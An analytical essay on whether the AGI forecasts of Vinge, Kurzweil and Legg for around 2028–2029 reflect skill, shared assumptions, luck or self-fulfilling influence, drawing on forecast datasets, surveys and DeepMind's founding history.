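Suppose three nurses record a patient's temperature as 39°C. If one read the thermometer and the other two copied her note, the ward has one reading. If all three read the same thermometer, the ward is protected against a misreading but not against a faulty thermometer. It would be protected against both only if each nurse used a different thermometer.

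A copied date adds evidence only if the person who copied it would have noticed a mistake. Someone who knows the subject and checks the reasoning before adopting the conclusion adds a little evidence, and how much depends on how likely the check was to catch an error.

Legg's forecast seems only partly independent of Kurzweil's. He went through the hardware data himself and correctly predicted that double exponential growth wouldn't last, which Kurzweil had missed. But both assumed that algorithms would appear once enough computing power and data were available, and Legg couldn't have detected a fault in that assumption because he had no separate way to test it.

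Forecasts can also depend on each other in a subtler way, through the choice of inputs. Kurzweil's date for hardware that matches the brain agrees with Moravec's only because Kurzweil assumed a large discount for the brain's kind of calculation. He may have had good reasons, but forecasters who adjust uncertain inputs until the answer looks sensible will tend to agree with what their circle already finds sensible, even if nobody copies a date.

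### The wider circle

Other people in the same circle named similar years. When Legg published his distribution in 2009, the programmer Tim Tyler commented that his own estimate, from October 2008, appeared to agree with it "to the year". Tyler's *How long before superintelligence?* shows a roughly bell-shaped curve that peaks around 2025, which was also the mode of Legg's distribution.

Tyler's curve was for superintelligence, which he defined as an agent vastly smarter than a human in most domains, while Legg's was for roughly human-level AGI. Tyler expected superintelligence soon after human-level AI, so his peak for human-level AI must have been slightly earlier than Legg's.

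The agreement isn't independent either. Tyler started from Moravec's work on the retina, checked it against later estimates from other parts of the brain, and concluded that human-level hardware would reach supercomputers in about 2010 and desktops in about 2020. He rejected Kurzweil's argument that the brain's design must fit in the genome as a guide to how hard the software would be, and preferred to track how well machines did on intelligence tests, above all Go. His 2025 is five years after his date for desktop hardware, much as Kurzweil's 2029 is six years after Kurzweil's own hardware date, but Tyler didn't derive 2025 from any of this.

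Tyler's page also reproduces a 1997 survey that shows how badly shared errors can mislead a group. People in computer Go were asked when a program would be world champion, and 28 of them gave a year. The median answer was about 2093. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world's top-ranked player by 2017. Four people had answered 2010 or earlier, and the other 24 had answered 2023 or later. If each person had been equally likely to guess too early or too late, independently of the others, a split at least this uneven would happen in about one in 5,600 surveys. Most of the respondents were presumably extrapolating from the same slow programs.

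Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. It used the same approach, comparing estimates of the brain's processing power, including Moravec's, with the growth of hardware. Bostrom, a philosopher, later added that, all things considered, he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. He doubted the date his own argument produced, and that doubt is a better guide to the argument's strength than another forecast of 2028 would be.

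The largest group to agree with Legg was at AGI-11, a 2011 research conference on AGI. AI Impacts summarises a survey of 60 participants, nearly half of whom believed that AGI would appear before 2030, so their median was probably close to that year. Legg gave an interviewer a 50% chance by 2028 in the same year as the conference. But few people who think AGI is a century away attend a conference on it. The contributors to the National Science Foundation-backed volume, who came from many fields, had given a median of 2085 a few years earlier. Most of that 55-year difference probably reflects who was in each group. Even if the conference sample had been unbiased, a correlation of 0.5 between its 60 opinions would make them worth about two independent ones.

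The choice of which forecasts to compare adds a further bias. People now group Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg together because their dates fell close to 2030. Moravec used the same hardware argument and arrived at 2050, so writers usually cite him as a source and seldom count him as a fourth forecaster. Selecting forecasts that agree would produce agreement even if the forecasters had guessed independently.

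### Shulman's challenge

In 2009, Carl Shulman objected that equally able people would not agree with Legg's 90% region of 2018 to 2036. His objection also raised a question about independence.

The objection could lower Legg's probability considerably. Suppose, for example, that he gave that window 90% and an equally able expert gave it 30%. If Legg thought each of them equally likely to have the better model, he should give it 60%. To stay near 90%, he would have to be almost certain that the other expert was mistaken.

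In the comments on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg relied on the rough agreement of the few people he had asked. He acknowledged that there was probably selection bias, both in whom he asked and in who chooses to study neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing power together.

The second part of that admission is more damaging. A neuroscientist who had looked into AGI and decided it was a century away would have little reason to spend time thinking about the singularity, so her conclusion would exclude her from Legg's sample. The people who remained would agree with him whether or not he was right.

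Legg mentioned another reason why he could not see the full range of opinion. Most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet, and they left AGI out of their papers for fear that academic colleagues would call them cranks. This could have hidden early forecasts as well as late ones.

Legg had also dismissed cognitive science, the field of Josh Tenenbaum, the dissenter Shulman named. When Shulman asked why, Legg said that he hadn't had much exposure to it, but that what he had seen seemed "shaky and speculative". He was partly right about where progress would come from, since machine learning did far more for AI than cognitive science did, but that doesn't settle whether Tenenbaum was wrong about the date. Shulman said Tenenbaum also had strong expertise in AI, and forecasters from outside Legg's circle were the least likely to share Legg's errors.

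Two years later Legg was less confident, at least for a while. The log-normal curve that fits his 2011 interview answers puts about 64% probability on 2018 to 2036, close to the figure he would have reached if he had taken an expert like Tenenbaum seriously. The record doesn't show whether Shulman's objection influenced this. The mode and mean that Legg restated that December again imply a probability of about 90% for those years.

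## Luck, and the dated forecasts that failed

A forecast can also be right by luck, meaning that the forecaster's method did not make the right answer likely. Suppose Meg, Raj and Lena are at a bus stop. Each says the bus will come in four minutes, and it does. Meg has read the timetable. Raj says "four minutes" whenever anyone asks. Lena has read the timetable for a different route, which happens to show the same time. Only Meg's method made the right answer likely, but a passenger who heard only their answers would think equally well of all three.

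Nobody knows yet whether Vinge, Kurzweil or Legg named the right year. If AGI arrives in about 2028, the credit they deserve will depend partly on how many other people named years that turned out wrong.

Forecasters whose dated predictions failed are easy to overlook. Once a forecast's date has passed, people tend to forget or mock it, while a forecast whose date is still ahead can keep attracting admirers. Statisticians call this kind of distortion survivorship bias.

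AGIRecord, a website that collects expired AI forecasts, lists Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) as a prediction of humanlike computers by 2010 and marks it incorrect. In July 2026 the news site Infobae said the same book had anticipated human-level AI in 2028.

*Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list, also gives 2010. It cites Yudkowsky's 2021 essay, in which an imaginary Moravec names that year.

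The book forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain by 2010, and this came true early. Moravec recalls that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured their speed at over 10 trillion operations a second, the book's figure for the brain. He therefore probably never made the forecast he is best known for getting wrong, though other forecasts of his did fail.

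Admirers are selective too. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews credits people who staked their careers on AI when he thought it a pretty bad bet. They deserve the credit, but columnists rarely write about people who staked their careers on a technology that stalled.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to count the forecasts that failed as well as those that survived. They used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled through a systematic literature search for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The database held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

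Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down, and if the forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year. If someone had dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. By these rules Vinge's range becomes 2017, and his forecast counts as a failure from 2018, although his range extended to 2030.

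The dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

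Forecasters may favor dates 16 to 25 years away because such dates are near enough to make their work seem important but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their current careers. In his 2015 review, Muehlhauser suggested a more innocent reason. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because less than ten seems too soon without a clear path to it and more than fifty seems overconfident.

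If many people keep saying "about twenty years", some of them will eventually be right. If AGI arrives in 2028, anyone who said "16 to 25 years" between 2003 and 2012 will have given a range that includes the right year. Legg wrote his blog post in 2009, when the mean of his forecast was nineteen years away.

But someone in the habit of forecasting AI about twenty years away has to keep moving the date. In 2019 that person would have said 2035 to 2044, and Legg was still saying 2028 four years later. Kurzweil also kept his date. So neither was simply saying "twenty years" each time, although keeping a date doesn't show that they had a better reason for choosing it.

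Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine had named in 2007. The law is the claim that AI experts expect AI to arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, so they rejected the law. Kurzweil fits it, since he will be 81 in 2029 and has written books about living long enough to benefit from future medicine. Legg doesn't, because he will be in his fifties in 2028.

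Armstrong and Sotala had expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at the data. People become good judges through repeated practice and quick feedback, and nobody gets either when forecasting a machine that has never existed.

They also distinguished grind, which is steady work that people can schedule fairly well, from insight, which nobody knows how to schedule. A forecast based on computing power treats AI as grind, and they thought it valid only if the forecaster showed that AI needed no new ideas. Forecasters often skipped that step. One of their examples of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought probably wouldn't happen soon because the problem had been open for so long.

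### The mistake in the study

The finding about experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. One column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", which seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. It marked 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had reported as expert, and left the other 33 unmarked. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, so the study had partly compared people with themselves. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

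Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field and counted again.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

After the correction, forecasters still favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. The claim that expertise made no difference no longer held, because AGI researchers and futurists gave much earlier dates than everyone else. Their earlier dates don't show that they knew more, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it.

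AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaner version of the data, with 65 predictions. The editors removed duplicates, survey summaries and predictions that weren't about general AI, and added a few that the collectors had missed. The correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait was −0.017, which is further evidence against the Maes-Garreau law. Forecasts from before and after 2000 had similar predicted waits, except that the six from before 1980 were all shorter than the median of 30 years. That would happen by chance 1.6% of the time.

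When Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, the median was 2030 both before and after the cleaning. Vinge's, Kurzweil's and Legg's dates were therefore typical of published forecasts, though unusual among scientists. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting opinions are more likely to volunteer them.

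The 65 forecasts were also a narrow sample. Muehlhauser (2016) counted five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by Alexander Kruel, who had sent Legg his questions in 2011. Together these make up about 70% of the total.

### The clearest misses

Muehlhauser also looked up the original texts of the early forecasts, and several turned out to be different from the versions people usually repeat.

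| Written | Forecaster | Event | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer is world chess champion | Within 10 years |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972–1989 |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines are technically able to do any work a person can do | By 1980 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines cause an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 |
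| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years |
| 1978 | Hans Moravec | Machines equivalent to people | Perhaps within ten years |

Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, was wrong by thirty years in his forecast about chess. He also forecast that machines would be able to do any work a person can do. People often date this forecast to 1965 and put its deadline in 1985, but Muehlhauser traced it to a 1960 text. In that text, Simon added that people would keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, some kinds of problem-solving or dealing with others face to face. He may not have meant human-level AI, but machines still couldn't do all the work a person can do by 1980 or 1985.

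Good is the clearest case, because he defined his event and gave a probability. As the years passed, he moved his central date from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. He expected to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one like a baby at many times the cost, and then to educate it. He based his 1970 date partly on cheap, fast electronics and the number of neurons in the brain, an early use of the argument that Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg later relied on.

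Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, may never have made the forecast he is most often mocked for. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it at the time and later called the quotation made up. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also misspelled the name of the robot in his article and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky's 1967 forecast is a fairer test. It allowed one generation, which had certainly passed by 2000.

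The researchers' less famous colleagues did better. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within twenty years, 32% expected it in twenty to fifty, and 42% thought it would take longer. AI Impacts records the median answer as fifty years, or 2022. If AGI arrives in 2028, that forecast will have been six years too early, 56 years after it was made. Few people quote it, because it was neither bold nor ridiculous. The famous misses are a selected group too, so the record of past forecasts isn't quite as bad as they suggest.

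### Moravec's moving date

Moravec's failed forecast is the most relevant to these three because it used almost the same argument. In his 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated in two ways that computers were a million times too weak to match a brain. He concluded that engineers could close the gap in ten years and that human equivalence might follow by the next decade.

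Moravec's forecast depended on someone spending billions of dollars to connect millions of microprocessors, and nobody did. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998) describes how the schedule changed. Updated versions of his article forecast human competence in multimillion-dollar computers in twenty years. His 1988 book forecast it in $10,000 computers in forty years, and his 1998 book in $1,000 computers, again in forty years.

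John McCarthy, founder of the laboratory where Moravec worked, objected at the start. He wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the ideas of the time might not be able to produce human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. He was right that hardware alone would not be enough. He also thought that the computers of 1976 could reach human level if someone programmed them well enough, but no evidence since has supported that.

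Kurzweil's date, like Moravec's, depended heavily on how much he expected people to spend. On Kurzweil's curve, computing power per dollar doubles every year, so multiplying the budget by a thousand makes the hardware date about ten years earlier. If $1,000 buys a brain's worth of calculation in 2023, $1 million buys it in about 2013 and $1 billion in about 2003. Adding the six years that Kurzweil allowed for software gives 2029, 2019 and 2009.

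Companies now spend billions on the computers that train AI systems, so the budget closest to actual spending would have given a date of 2009. If AGI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have underestimated both how much companies would spend and how long the software would take, and the two mistakes will have roughly cancelled out, which would be the same kind of luck Lena had at the bus stop.

### Thirty people and a calendar

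Suppose 30 people each name a year at random between 1980 and 2050, and AGI arrives in 2028. A guess counts as a hit if it falls within two years of 2028, from 2026 to 2030. Five of the 71 possible years are hits, so each person has about a 7% chance. The chance that all 30 miss is (66/71)^30, or 11%, so the chance that at least one of them hits is 89%.

| People guessing | Chance of at least one hit | Chance of at least three hits |
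|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | – |
| 5 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 52% | 3% |
| 30 | 89% | 35% |
| 65 | 99% | 84% |

AI Impacts' collection has forecasts from 65 people. If they had all guessed at random, three or more would probably still have come close to the right year, so finding three close forecasts would be very weak evidence of skill.

If one of the 30 is instead skilled and has a 35% chance of a hit, five times as high as everyone else's, the chance of at least one hit rises only from 89% to 92%. Hearing that somebody was right therefore gives almost no reason to think that the group contained a skilled forecaster. If we already know that it contains one, each person starts with a 3% chance of being that forecaster, and a hit raises that person's chance to about 15%.

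Real forecasters' published dates cluster around 2030 rather than falling at random, so several hits near that year are more likely than the table shows, and each one is less impressive.

### Does the calculation apply to Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg?

Nobody picked these three after the event. Vinge was widely known for the singularity by the 1990s, and Kurzweil for his 2029 forecast by the mid-2000s, when most experts thought the date absurd. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used Kurzweil's Turing test forecast as their example of one clear enough to check. For someone chosen in advance, the relevant chance of a hit is 7%, not 89%. But Simon, Minsky, Good and Moravec were also prominent, and their early dates failed. If about five well-known people had each named a random year, the chance of at least one hit would have been 31%. Kurzweil's prominence greatly reduces the selection effect but does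 not remove it.

It helps Legg less. In 2009 he was a junior researcher with a blog, and one of 37 people whose interview answers AI Impacts later tabulated. He is well known today because he co-founded DeepMind, which is famous because AI succeeded. If progress had stalled in 2012, few people would remember his forecast, and interviewers might instead be talking to a researcher who had predicted 2090.

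Legg's probabilities limit how much credit he can claim. The log-normal curve that fits his 2009 figures gives about a 30% chance that AGI arrives between 2026 and 2030. Someone who in 2010 thought every year to 2050 equally likely would have given those five years 12%. If AGI arrives then, Legg will have given the correct period about 2.4 times the probability that person did, which is respectable but not extraordinary. The probabilities don't correct for the choice of Legg over the other people Kruel interviewed, whose median answer for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035, seven years later than his.

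The best defence against the charge of luck is the argument that Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg all gave for their dates, because other people can check whether it made those dates likely. A randomly chosen year would have no such argument behind it. But Moravec used the same argument to reach 1988, so relying on it doesn't show that a forecast was more than luck. The defence also needs evidence that the argument worked better in the 1990s than in the 1970s.

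### What would show skill

AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records the reasoning behind each date, so readers can check whether other people who used the method in the 1990s also forecast dates near 2030. The table adds Moravec's 1998 figure.

| Written | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | David Waltz, AI researcher | Hardware in 2017, human-level AI perhaps 20 years later |
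| 1993 | Vinge | Less than 30 years away |
| 1993 | Dani Eder | 2035 |
| 1996 | Yudkowsky | 2021, for a singularity |
| 1997 | Nick Bostrom | Plausibly by about 2033, for superintelligence |
| 1998 | Moravec | 2038 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | 2029 |

The dates run from the early 2020s to the late 2030s, and 2029 is near the middle. Anyone who extrapolated computing power in the 1990s would probably have named a year within about a decade of 2030, so Kurzweil's date was not arbitrary. If AGI arrives around then, much of his success will be due to the method, and he will deserve credit for trusting it when experts laughed. Naming 2029 rather than 2021 or 2038 would still have taken a good deal of luck.

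Agreement of this kind shows only that the method gives consistent answers, and these forecasters also read one another's work. To show that the method gives right answers, we would have to compare their forecasts with those of people who used another method or none. Peter Voss, an AI entrepreneur, used another method in 2007. He argued that other researchers were ignoring shortcuts and that AI was less than ten years away, probably less than five. His forecast had failed by 2017.

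Grace's correction is less encouraging, because the forecasts based only on expert intuition looked much like the rest, many of which came with models or arguments. She warns against reading much into this, since the same person might give reasons on one occasion and not on another. But if people who gave no reasons gave similar dates to people who did, the reasons may have had little effect on the dates.

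Open Philanthropy had a similar problem when it studied old forecasts made ten or more years ahead. For most of them it had no simple baseline, so it couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult or easy to make.

Armstrong and Sotala proposed a way to examine a forecasting method without waiting for the outcome. They imagine that history had gone slightly differently in a way that would not change the forecast, and ask whether the forecast would still be believable. If researchers at Google had not invented the transformer in 2017 and nobody else had thought of it until 2027, Kurzweil's curve would still give 2029, but hardly anyone would now expect AGI by then. His method therefore implicitly assumes that somebody would have found a good enough algorithm on time anyway. Whether a hit in 2029 can be credited to skill depends on whether that assumption is right or the transformer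 was a lucky discovery.

The method's intermediate predictions can also be tested. In 1998 Moravec matched the computing power of future machines to that of animal brains and forecast four generations of robot, a decade apart. The first, with a lizard's sense of space, would arrive by 2010, and later generations would add a mouse's ability to adapt, a monkey's imagination and finally human reasoning. Small home vacuum robots arrived by 2005, as he expected, but general-purpose robots did not arrive by 2010. Machines learned to reason about mathematics at the level of leading researchers while robots still struggled with ordinary housework. The method therefore got the order of the steps wrong, even if its final date turns out to be right.

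## Whether the dates helped to bring about what they predicted

A forecast can also come true because people believe it and act on it. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, named this idea and illustrated it with an imaginary bank. One Wednesday in 1932, a rumour spreads that the Last National Bank, which is sound, can't pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and by the end of the next day the bank has failed.

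The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that self-fulfilling prophecies occur only in human affairs, since no prediction about Halley's comet changes its orbit. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, mentions that the philosopher Karl Popper later called the idea the "Oedipus effect", after the king whose parents brought about a prophecy by trying to escape it.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at first. Nobody can show that the forecast of AGI by 2028 was false in 2009, so a broader definition suits the three dates better. Under it, a forecast is self-fulfilling if people who act on it help to bring about the event. The test is whether AGI arrives sooner than it would have if Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg had not published their dates.

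### Moore's law as a plan

The best-documented case in technology is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. His graph had only five points, and it showed the number doubling every year. He predicted that the number would keep doubling for at least ten years and reach 65,000 by 1975. According to Mollick's (2006) history of the law, the forecast proved quite accurate.

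Chipmakers then began to use the prediction as a target. They depend on other companies for machines and materials, and those companies have to start work years before anyone can make the next chip. If they all expect the same rate of improvement, each can have its part ready in time. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore designed the law partly for this purpose. Intel could keep to the schedule only if its suppliers did, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up national and international technology roadmaps. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

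Belief in Moore's law wasn't always enough to keep the industry on schedule, though. Mollick argues that the law looks so accurate partly because people kept revising it. In 1975 Moore changed the doubling time from one year to about two, and a popular version later settled on eighteen months. He had expected the slowdown to come around 1980, after a new kind of memory chip had used up the gains from clever design. But that chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slowdown came almost at once, even though the whole industry wanted the faster rate to continue.

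Engineers could also learn much more from Moore's law than they can from a date for AGI. A supplier that knows chips must hold twice as many transistors in two years can work out what to build and check whether it's on schedule. A forecast of AGI by 2028 doesn't help an engineer do either. The closest equivalent in AI is the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, formulas that relate how well a language model predicts text to its size, the amount of its training data and the computing used to train it. Companies use them to plan larger models. As with Moore's law, keeping to the trend takes constant work. In Patel's *Demis Hassabis*, an interview from early 2024, Hassabis said that researchers have to adjust their methods at each new scale, and that they would want to increase computing by no more than about ten times in one step.

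Kurzweil and Legg based their dates on the growth of computing power. Moore's law, itself a forecast, helped to sustain that growth, so their dates relied on an earlier self-fulfilling forecast, whatever effect their own forecasts had.

### From the forecasts to DeepMind

The dates could have sped up AI progress if people persuaded by them founded companies, raised money from investors, and spent it on computers and researchers. DeepMind is the best place to look for this effect because Legg helped to found it.

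In 2009, the year he published his distribution, Legg wrote on his blog about how to fund AGI research. He thought the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, wanted a single coordinated project to build a provably safe system, and he considered "betting on one horse" almost certain to fail. He instead proposed something like a venture capital firm for AGI, which would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and develop general safety ideas in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the priority would be to make its design as safe as possible.

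So Legg was thinking about funding and dates at the same time, but the proposal does not depend on 2028. His audience was also small. Wood counted 50 people at the London talk that October where Legg described his scenario for the early 2020s.

Hassabis, a more important listener, met Legg at University College London, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. In an April 2026 interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, Hassabis recalled Legg's blog posts and said that the founders had extrapolated computing power and algorithmic progress to get a figure of about twenty years. He had told Patel much the same in 2024. He was recalling these events more than a decade later, but Legg's dated posts confirm that the forecast came before the company.

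Counted from 2010, the plan's twenty years end in 2030, two years after Legg's mean forecast. On the curve that fits his 2009 figures, AGI has about a 73% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, so the plan left some room for delay.

Hassabis wanted to build AI long before he met Legg. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that in 1997 Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day write a program to beat the world's best Go player. Charles Matthews, who taught him Go at Cambridge, says that by the age of 20 Hassabis had worked out what he needed to do before going into AI. He ran a games studio and then took a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg's forecast can't have given him the ambition, but it may have helped convince him that he could achieve it within his working life.

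The link to investors has better evidence. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference that Kurzweil helped start in 2006 and that was named after the idea Vinge had popularized. Hodson writes that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted to meet Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. DeepMind later raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

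Thiel's reason for caring about AGI doesn't quite fit the theory. At the 2009 summit he said his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long, and someone sure that AGI would arrive by 2028 would have had less reason to pay for it. DeepMind's mission statement gave no date. As Hodson reports it, the company would "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Kurzweil and Vinge had helped create a place where Hassabis could meet a rich believer, but there's no sign that either man's year mattered to Thiel.

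Believing in AGI was not enough to raise money for it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had done as much as anyone to popularise the term, and he believed in AGI as strongly as Legg did. In October 2010, a month before DeepMind's official founding, he explained in *What would it take to move rapidly* (2010) what he would need to make fast progress towards AGI, and wrote that his answer had hardly changed in five years. His company could still pay for only a small amount of work on his system, OpenCog, mostly with income from customer projects.

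### Google

Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012 to work on machine learning and language. By his own account, he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, to invest in a company he wanted to start, and Page offered him a job instead. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. According to Hodson, the sale gave the early investors a 5,000% return.

Page clearly took Kurzweil seriously, but he had his own reasons to want AI. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and according to Hodson, Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Kurzweil's forecasts may have encouraged him but probably didn't give him the idea.

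The sale gave DeepMind access to Google's cash and computing power, and much of the money went on staff. In 2017 the company spent £200 million on them and lost £282 million. In *DeepMind*, a set of extracts from the company's podcast, Legg recalls that around 2010 other researchers treated AGI as "lunatic fringe", rolled their eyes and walked away, and that some of them later applied to work for him. His forecast had been public throughout, so something else must have changed their minds.

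### Musk, Son and OpenAI

Famous people have named years close to 2029. Hassabis cited Legg, but there is much weaker evidence that the others got their dates from Kurzweil or Legg.

Elon Musk wrote in May 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. In March 2024 he replied to a clip of Kurzweil repeating his forecast, saying that AI would probably be smarter than any single person the following year, and smarter than everyone combined by 2029. He knew Kurzweil's date by then, but he disagreed with it.

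Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is the clearest case of someone spending money because of a date. At a conference in Barcelona in 2017, he said the singularity would come within thirty years, and that this was why he was in a hurry to raise money and invest it. He was raising the Vision Fund, which reached nearly $100 billion. His forecast is close to Kurzweil's 2045, though I know of no statement in which Son credits him.

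Very little of that money paid for progress towards AGI. The fund bought large stakes in companies such as Uber and WeWork, and in 2019 it sold its shares in Nvidia, whose chips were later used to train most of the leading AI systems. SoftBank became a major investor in OpenAI only after ChatGPT had succeeded. By June 2024 Son was predicting that AI would be one to ten times smarter than people by 2030.

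OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is the same year as in Legg's forecast, but nothing links the two. OpenAI's date is for a system that can carry out research projects by itself, whether or not it can do everything else that people can. It is also a target. Company targets like this resemble the chip industry's roadmaps much more than the forecasts of Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg do, because managers can assign people and computers to meet them.

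### Did Hassabis follow Legg?

Hassabis's forecasts have varied much more than his recent statements suggest. The January 2025 figure below comes from an interview discussed in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, and the January 2026 figure comes from The Tech Download's *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely* (2026).

| When he spoke | What he said | Years this implies |
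|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Would not be surprised by AGI-like systems within a decade | By 2034 |
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years away | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 | Could still be five to ten years away | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | A window of five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | A very good chance within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, possibly sooner | About 2030 |
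| October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | 2028–2029 |

Hassabis's estimate was already close to Legg's in January 2025. It then moved later and came back in 2026. Legg stayed at 2028 throughout, so his date can't explain movements in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo and the Metaculus forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025, so Hassabis was probably reacting to the same news as they were, or to the same change of mood. Tom's Guide attributes part of his latest revision to the progress of AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks. In May he had called them essentially a practice run for AGI.

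Legg probably had more influence on Hassabis's starting estimate. DeepMind's plan pointed to 2030, and until October 2026 every estimate in the table either included that year or began just after it. Hassabis's latest estimate is the first to put AGI clearly ahead of the plan.

In April 2026, the 20VC interviewer asked Hassabis whether his view had changed over time, and he answered "Not really". The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* therefore reported that his assessment had not changed since 2010. His published estimate had moved twice in the previous fifteen months, though his overall plan may not have changed.

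### Would the money have come anyway?

The rival account is that progress in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, attracted investors, who would have funded it whatever anyone had forecast. In 2012 a network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google bought their small company within months, and at the end of 2013 Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, to run a new AI laboratory.

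The companies wanted Hinton and LeCun because neural networks were already good at recognising images and speech, not because either man was promising AGI soon. Hinton has said that until about 2023 he thought AGI was thirty to fifty years away or more, and LeCun still argues that today's language models won't lead to AGI.

Merton could check which way causation ran in one of his own examples. White union members in the United States kept Black workers out because they believed that Black workers broke strikes, and many of the excluded workers then had little choice but to take strikebreakers' jobs. Where unions admitted Black workers, this strikebreaking virtually disappeared. The early investments in deep learning provide a roughly equivalent check, because companies made them without believing in a near date.

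The timing also favors the rival account. Kurzweil published his 2029 forecast in 1999, and for more than a decade researchers who said they were building AGI raised very little. The large sums came after the results. DeepMind raised £2 million in 2010 and sold for $600 million in 2014. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related work in 2026.

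The founders of DeepMind didn't foresee the approach that eventually drew most of this money. Hassabis told Patel that the success of simply making models larger had surprised almost everyone, including the people who first worked on it. Five years earlier, he said, he would have guessed that another breakthrough was needed.

Those who credit the forecasts can reply that Thiel's money came two years before the Toronto result, and that a small sum matters most when nobody else is funding the work. Hodson says that AlphaGo's win in 2016 came a decade earlier than experts had predicted. Hassabis thinks it persuaded many others that these systems were ready to scale. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible.

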